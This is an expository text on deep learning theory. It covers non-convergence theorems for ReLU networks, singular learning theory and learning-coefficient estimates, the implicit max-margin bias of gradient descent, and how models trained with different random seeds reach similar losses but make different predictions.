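The setting still differs from ordinary training. The theorem covers networks with a single output and smooth activation functions, such as tanh, that are bounded at least in the last hidden layer. It uses squared error rather than cross-entropy as the loss. Its noise is isotropic, whereas minibatch noise depends on the weights and can vanish, as it does at the saddle of the two-weight coin. The networks are also wider than those in the best noiseless proofs, so the advance is that the weights can move more freely.

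### Units that never switch on

Another theorem seems to contradict all of this. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) proved in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that for fully connected ReLU networks with squared error, the probability that training fails to reach the lowest possible training loss tends to one as the networks grow. The result covers SGD, momentum, Adam and several other methods, with any step sizes.

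The reason is that some units are inactive from the start. If a unit in the first hidden layer receives a negative input for every possible x, its output is always zero, and the gradient for its weights is zero too. SGD doesn't change those weights, and neither does Adam, whose running averages stay at zero, so the unit remains inactive whatever happens in the rest of the network.

For example, let x be a single number between 0 and 1, and let a unit compute ReLU(wx + b) with w and b drawn from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The unit is inactive if b and w + b are both negative, which has probability 3/8. Among 50 such units, the chance that fewer than three are inactive is about 3 in 100 million.

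Three inactive units are enough for the proof because three ReLU units can make a narrow bump. The function

ReLU(x − 1.5) − 2ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 2.5)

is 0.5 at x = 2 and zero outside the interval from 1.5 to 2.5. If the network's prediction is wrong at x = 2 and no other example lies in that interval, adding a multiple of this bump reduces the error there and changes nothing else. A network with three unused units can therefore always do better by using them, but gradient descent can't activate them.

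This works only if some error remains to be corrected. Do and colleagues assume that, with probability tending to one, no weights fit the data exactly. The kernel theorems concern networks with enough units to fit every example, so the lowest loss is zero and the remaining active units can reach it. A wide enough network can always fit a fixed data set with distinct inputs, so the assumption can hold for ever wider networks only if the data set grows too.

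The number of inputs matters too. The proof counts a first-layer unit as inactive only if it is negative on the whole cube of possible inputs. With 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, this requires the bias to outweigh the sum of all the positive weights. If weights and biases start at the same scale, that sum is typically more than 1,000 times their standard deviation, so such units almost never occur. For a network of fixed depth, the probability still tends to one, but only at absurd widths. (Real images fill only a small part of the cube, so a unit can be inactive on all of them more often than this.)

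Do and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't show that training fails. Training may still reach a loss close to the lowest one, but convergence to a global minimum wouldn't then explain its success. The example makes such a loss plausible. If 3/8 of the units in a wide layer are inactive, gradient descent is training a layer 5/8 as wide, and that narrower network's lowest loss may be only slightly higher.

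Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved a related theorem about the population loss in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*. For any fully connected network with at least one hidden layer, training has a positive probability of failing to reach the lowest population loss if the activation function has a flat stretch and the best prediction depends on the input. The probability can be tiny. In a network with one hidden layer of ten of the units above, all ten are inactive with probability (3/8)¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the network can then learn only a constant. The probability of failure tends to one as networks get deeper, if their layers are not too wide.

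None of these theorems establishes whether training a large language model reaches the highest likelihood. The kernel argument assumes a network with far more parameters than training examples, but a model such as DeepSeek-V4 has only about one parameter for every twenty training tokens. The non-convergence theorems don't apply directly either, because they cover fully connected networks and not transformers. Nobody knows the lowest training loss that such a model could reach, so nobody can measure how far above it training stops.

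## What the fitted network inherits from maximum likelihood theory

Suppose that training did reach the highest likelihood. For a simple model like the coin, classical theory describes the result in detail. As the number n of independent examples grows,

- the maximum likelihood estimate converges in probability to the true parameter (consistency);
- √n times its error approaches a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance I⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information (asymptotic normality);
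- no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller limiting covariance (efficiency).

If the model is wrong, the pseudo-true parameter replaces the true one and the sandwich covariance replaces I⁻¹.

These results also imply how much the population loss exceeds its minimum. An error e in the parameters raises the loss by about ½eᵀIe. Averaging this over errors with covariance I⁻¹/n gives d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters. For a coin tossed 100 times, this is 0.005. For DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 0.024 per token, but networks don't meet most of the theorems' conditions.

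| Condition | In a deep network |
|---|---|
| Independent examples from one source | Plausible for shuffled photographs, doubtful for text |
| Only one parameter value gives the best distribution | Fails, because of symmetries and redundant units |
| Invertible Fisher information | Usually fails |
| Smooth log-likelihood | Holds for tanh, fails at the kinks of ReLU |
| The likelihood has a maximum | Fails if the network can separate the classes |
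| d stays fixed while n grows | Rarely holds, since people build larger networks for larger data sets |
| The estimate is the exact maximiser | Usually unknown |

### Many parameters, one distribution

In a network with one hidden layer of ten tanh units, reordering the units along with their weights doesn't change the output, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output either, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign combinations. So about 3.7 billion parameter settings give exactly the same distribution.

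These copies alone cause little difficulty. They are usually isolated points, so we could restrict the parameters to a region containing only one of them and apply the classical theorems there.

A more serious problem for ReLU networks is that their Fisher information matrix has no inverse. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, so each hidden unit adds a direction in which the parameters can move without changing the distribution. The derivative of the log-likelihood in that direction is zero for every example. The Fisher information is the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient, so it has a zero eigenvalue.

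The two-weight coin shows this in miniature. The gradient for one toss is proportional to (b, a), so the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the matrix

(b², ab)

(ab, a²)

Multiplying this matrix by the direction (a, −b) gives zero. Huang and Deng link the many flat directions of trained networks to such symmetries. They also cite a proof that, in sufficiently overparameterised ReLU networks, the weight settings with the lowest training loss form one connected set.

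Redundant units can also make the Fisher information degenerate. If the weight out of a tanh unit is zero, the weights into it have no effect. This can happen at the best parameters whenever the network has more units than it needs, which depends on the data source. If the two-weight coin is fair, its true log-odds ab is zero, so the true parameters form two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. Where they cross, the Fisher information is zero in every direction.

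*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise.

### What fails in a singular model

The usual standard errors come from the inverse of the Fisher information, so they don't exist for the separate weights a and b. The predictions can still be precise. After 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the product ab has a standard error of 0.22, the same as the log-odds in the one-parameter model.

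Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare the fit with and without some extra parameters, can fail badly. If the extra parameters are useless and the model is regular, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. With two extra parameters, twice the gain then exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose 100 well-separated inputs have outputs that are pure Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and the model can add a narrow bump to a prediction of zero. Three ReLU units can make such a bump, which has two parameters, its position and its height. The best-fitting bump is at the input with the most extreme output and matches that output exactly, so twice the gain in log-likelihood is the largest of the 100 squared outputs. This exceeds the test's threshold of 5.99 about 76% of the time, so the test usually detects a bump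 that isn't there. The theory fails because the position has no effect when the height is zero.

Penalties based on the number of parameters also fail. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing between models, subtracts (d/2) ln n from the log-likelihood, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. So it penalises the two-weight coin twice as much as the plain coin, although both models describe the same distributions.

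### Watanabe's learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as we demand a lower loss. In a regular model, the parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid. Its width in each of the d directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). In general, the volume behaves like a constant times

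ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an excess loss of (u + v)². The parameters with excess loss below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1. For the fair two-weight coin, the excess loss is about (ab)²/8. Near the point where the two lines of true parameters cross, λ is again 1/2, but the crossing makes the multiplicity 2.

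Watanabe studied Bayesian inference, which averages over parameters instead of choosing one. He proved that the penalty for complexity is λ ln n to leading order, rather than (d/2) ln n, and that the expected excess loss of the averaged prediction is about λ/n, rather than d/(2n).

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) interprets the penalty as the length of a message. Suppose we send someone a data set by first sending a model and then sending the data in a code based on that model. It's worth specifying the parameters only precisely enough to bring the excess loss down to about 1/n. Parameters that good fill about (1/n)^λ of the parameter space, so identifying that region takes a message of λ ln n nats. For a regular model with a billion examples, this is about 15 bits per parameter, and a singular model needs fewer.

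The penalty can also change which solution is best as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another but a learning coefficient 50 higher. The Bayesian criterion favours the simpler solution until 0.001n exceeds 50 ln n, which happens at about 670,000 examples. Researchers have seen similar shifts during SGD training, but Urdshals and colleagues note that the theory explains only the Bayesian version.

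For maximum likelihood itself, Watanabe showed that the excess loss still shrinks like 1/n if the model contains the true distribution and the parameters stay in a bounded set. The constant comes from the maximum of a random process instead of being λ, much as the best bump matched the most extreme of 100 outputs. The results above also assume independent examples, which Urdshals and colleagues consider a severe weakness for language data.

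### Estimates on real networks

Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate λ near a trained network's weights w*. They sample other weights nearby, favouring those with a low training loss, and compute

(n/ln n) × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at w*)

If the loss is quadratic, each direction in which it rises contributes about 1/2, so the estimate for a regular model is d/2.

The method was accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact answer is available. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimate and raised the test accuracy, even though most of the training losses were close to zero.

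Large language models are harder to measure this way. Urdshals and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and got estimates in the hundreds. They call such values unrealistic, since 300 would match a regular model with only 600 parameters. They still found the estimates useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model. Over long stretches of training, the estimate rose linearly with the number of rounding levels the weights needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Because both quantities increase during training, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

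Ji and colleagues found one reason for the strange values. In Pythia-1B, the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, so it measures the loss far from the trained network. They instead measured the curvature within a region where the predictions barely change, for each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) on a bracket-matching task. They counted a direction as constrained if its curvature exceeded a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff by a factor of 100 raised the count about sixteenfold, and there was no gap in the curvature values to show where to set it. So these measurements don't provide an effective number of parameters to use in place of d.

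Exact values would help check such estimates, but they are known for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds at some singular parameters of small networks.

### When the likelihood has no maximum

Suppose a classifier gives the answer yes with probability sigmoid(wx), and the training data are a yes at x = 1 and a no at x = −1. The average loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which falls towards zero as w grows, just as it did for ten heads in ten. When w is large, the slope is about −e^(−w), so gradient flow follows

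dw/dt = e^(−w)

The solution is w ≈ ln t, so the weight is about 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million, while the loss falls like 1/t.

With several weights, the direction in which they grow also matters, because it determines how the model classifies new inputs. Take two examples labelled yes, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), and start both weights at zero. If we approximate the loss at logit v by e^(−v), gradient flow on the summed loss gives

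w₁ = ln(t + 1)

w₂ = ½ ln(4t + 1)

The ratio w₂/w₁ slowly approaches ½, falling from 0.60 at t = 1,000 to 0.55 at t = 1,000,000. The direction (1, ½) has the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest example. With this direction, both examples are 0.89 from the boundary.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for every data set a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution. This holds from any starting point if the step size is constant and small enough. It happens because the loss on each example shrinks exponentially with its logit. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary contribute almost all of the gradient, so the weights turn to increase those examples' distance from it. For almost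 all such data sets, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

The likelihood alone doesn't explain this choice, since scaling up any separating direction brings the likelihood arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers call such a preference the algorithm's implicit bias, and it can affect accuracy. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that if the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions classify the training data correctly, but only some work well on new data. Known bounds guarantee better accuracy for larger margins.

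Momentum and random sampling don't change the limiting direction, but Adam reached a different one in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues. The direction also depends on the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studied losses with different tails, and Soudry and colleagues report that those with polynomial tails don't lead to the maximum margin.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases are an example. The limit for homogeneous networks satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but it may not have the largest margin overall. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li also saw the margin keep growing on real image data after the training error had reached zero.

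### Accuracy improves while the likelihood gets worse

Growing weights have a practical cost. If a model gives a wrong answer with a logit of −2 for the true label, its loss on that example is 2.13. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier makes the logit −4 and the loss 4.02, although the answer is the same. Soudry and colleagues saw this effect when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10:

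| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the classifier became more accurate. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier.

The probabilities did get worse. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. A classifier becomes overconfident as its weights grow. This is often corrected by dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. The division doesn't change which class is most probable, so the accuracy stays the same.

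Large language models that make a single pass through their data are far from this regime, because their training loss stays well above zero.

### Where the excess loss comes from

We can split the gap between a trained network's population loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could have into three parts:

- Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one that the network can represent.
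- Estimation error is the extra population loss from minimising the training loss instead of the population loss.
- Optimisation error is the difference in population loss between the weights that training produced and the exact minimiser of the training loss.

For the fair coin that landed heads in seven of ten tosses, the approximation error is zero because the model includes the fair coin, and the estimation error is 0.780 − 0.693 = 0.087. If we stop gradient descent early, at 0.66 instead of 0.7, the population loss is 0.747, so the optimisation error is −0.033. It is negative because stopping early kept the estimate closer to the true value of 0.5, so a better optimiser would have made the predictions worse.

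When each update uses a fresh example, there is no fixed training set to overfit. The convergence theorems then apply directly to the population loss, and the estimation and optimisation errors merge into a single error that depends on the number of examples used. The loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the population loss at the current parameters.

Later passes over the data lack this guarantee. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared one pass with 32 repetitions of the data in small language models. It tested a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which has more parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

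| Model | Passes | Training loss | Loss on held-out web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.86 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.27 |
| Mixture of experts | 1 | 4.26 | 4.53 |
| Mixture of experts | 32 | 3.17 | 6.04 |

Repetition lowered the training loss and raised the held-out loss in both cases. The mixture of experts was better after one pass but much worse after 32. The results are averages over five random seeds, and the held-out losses varied by only about 0.02 between seeds. The training and held-out texts came from different collections, so the gap between their losses after one pass isn't necessarily due to overfitting.

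### How fast the error can shrink

Statisticians have proved rates at which deep networks can learn. A well-known theorem by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber, published in 2020, concerns regression with Gaussian noise and sparse ReLU networks with bounded weights. If the true function has smoothness β (roughly, β bounded derivatives) and depends on t variables, the expected squared error shrinks like

n^(−2β/(2β + t))

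up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2 and t = 10, making the error ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as much data. But suppose the function is built up in stages from functions of two variables each, all with β = 2. The theorem then allows us to use t = 2, and about 32 times as much data is enough. A deep network can take advantage of such structure without anyone specifying it in advance.

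The theorem covers any estimate whose training loss is close enough to the lowest loss these sparse networks can achieve. However, it doesn't show that SGD finds such an estimate, and ordinary training doesn't produce the required sparsity.

Other theorems, such as those of Li and colleagues, cover the output of SGD but assume a strongly convex loss, which excludes deep networks. Results on gradient descent for deep networks typically rely on very wide networks that train lazily, meaning that their weights stay close to their initial values.

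### Equal likelihood, different behaviour

The population loss doesn't depend on the network's predictions for inputs that never occur in the data source. Suppose a classifier has two input features that are always equal in the data, both 1 or both −1. Its logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the likelihood depends only on w₁ + w₂. If the best sum is 4, the weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) give the same likelihood. But for the input (1, −1), they give probabilities of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02.

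This is the same kind of flat direction as in Ji and colleagues' (u + v)² example. Unlike rescaling a ReLU unit, moving along it changes the model's predictions on other inputs. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. The prediction for (1, −1) therefore depends only on the random initialisation, however much data we collect.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that real networks have this problem. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly related to accuracy on distorted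 ones, so testing on ordinary images would not have identified the more robust classifiers.

D'Amour and colleagues still found the problem in a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. They compared copies that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning. Accuracy varied between copies by 0.1 points on ordinary images and by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

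Calibration can differ too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. There were only 287 test images from the fifth type, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Even on the original data source, equal likelihood doesn't imply equal calibration. Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half are fair. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of heads is calibrated and has an expected loss of 0.611. A second model distinguishes the two kinds, predicting 90% for the biased coins and 78.9% for the fair ones. Its expected loss is also 0.611, because its better predictions for the biased coins offset its overconfidence about the fair ones.

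In language models, the overall loss varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters. The predictions can still differ considerably. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike up to step 256, while the models were learning how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as the models began to use context, their predictions moved apart even though their losses kept falling.

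Later in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the models finished further apart than they were before training. The largest model in the study had 410 million parameters, so the results don't show how far this process goes in models of modern size.

Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity was fairly stable across seeds, but accuracy on several benchmarks varied widely, even when the models saw the data in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Averaging over many tasks can hide larger differences on individual ones,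 and standard benchmarks may not include the unusual inputs on which D'Amour and colleagues found the largest differences.
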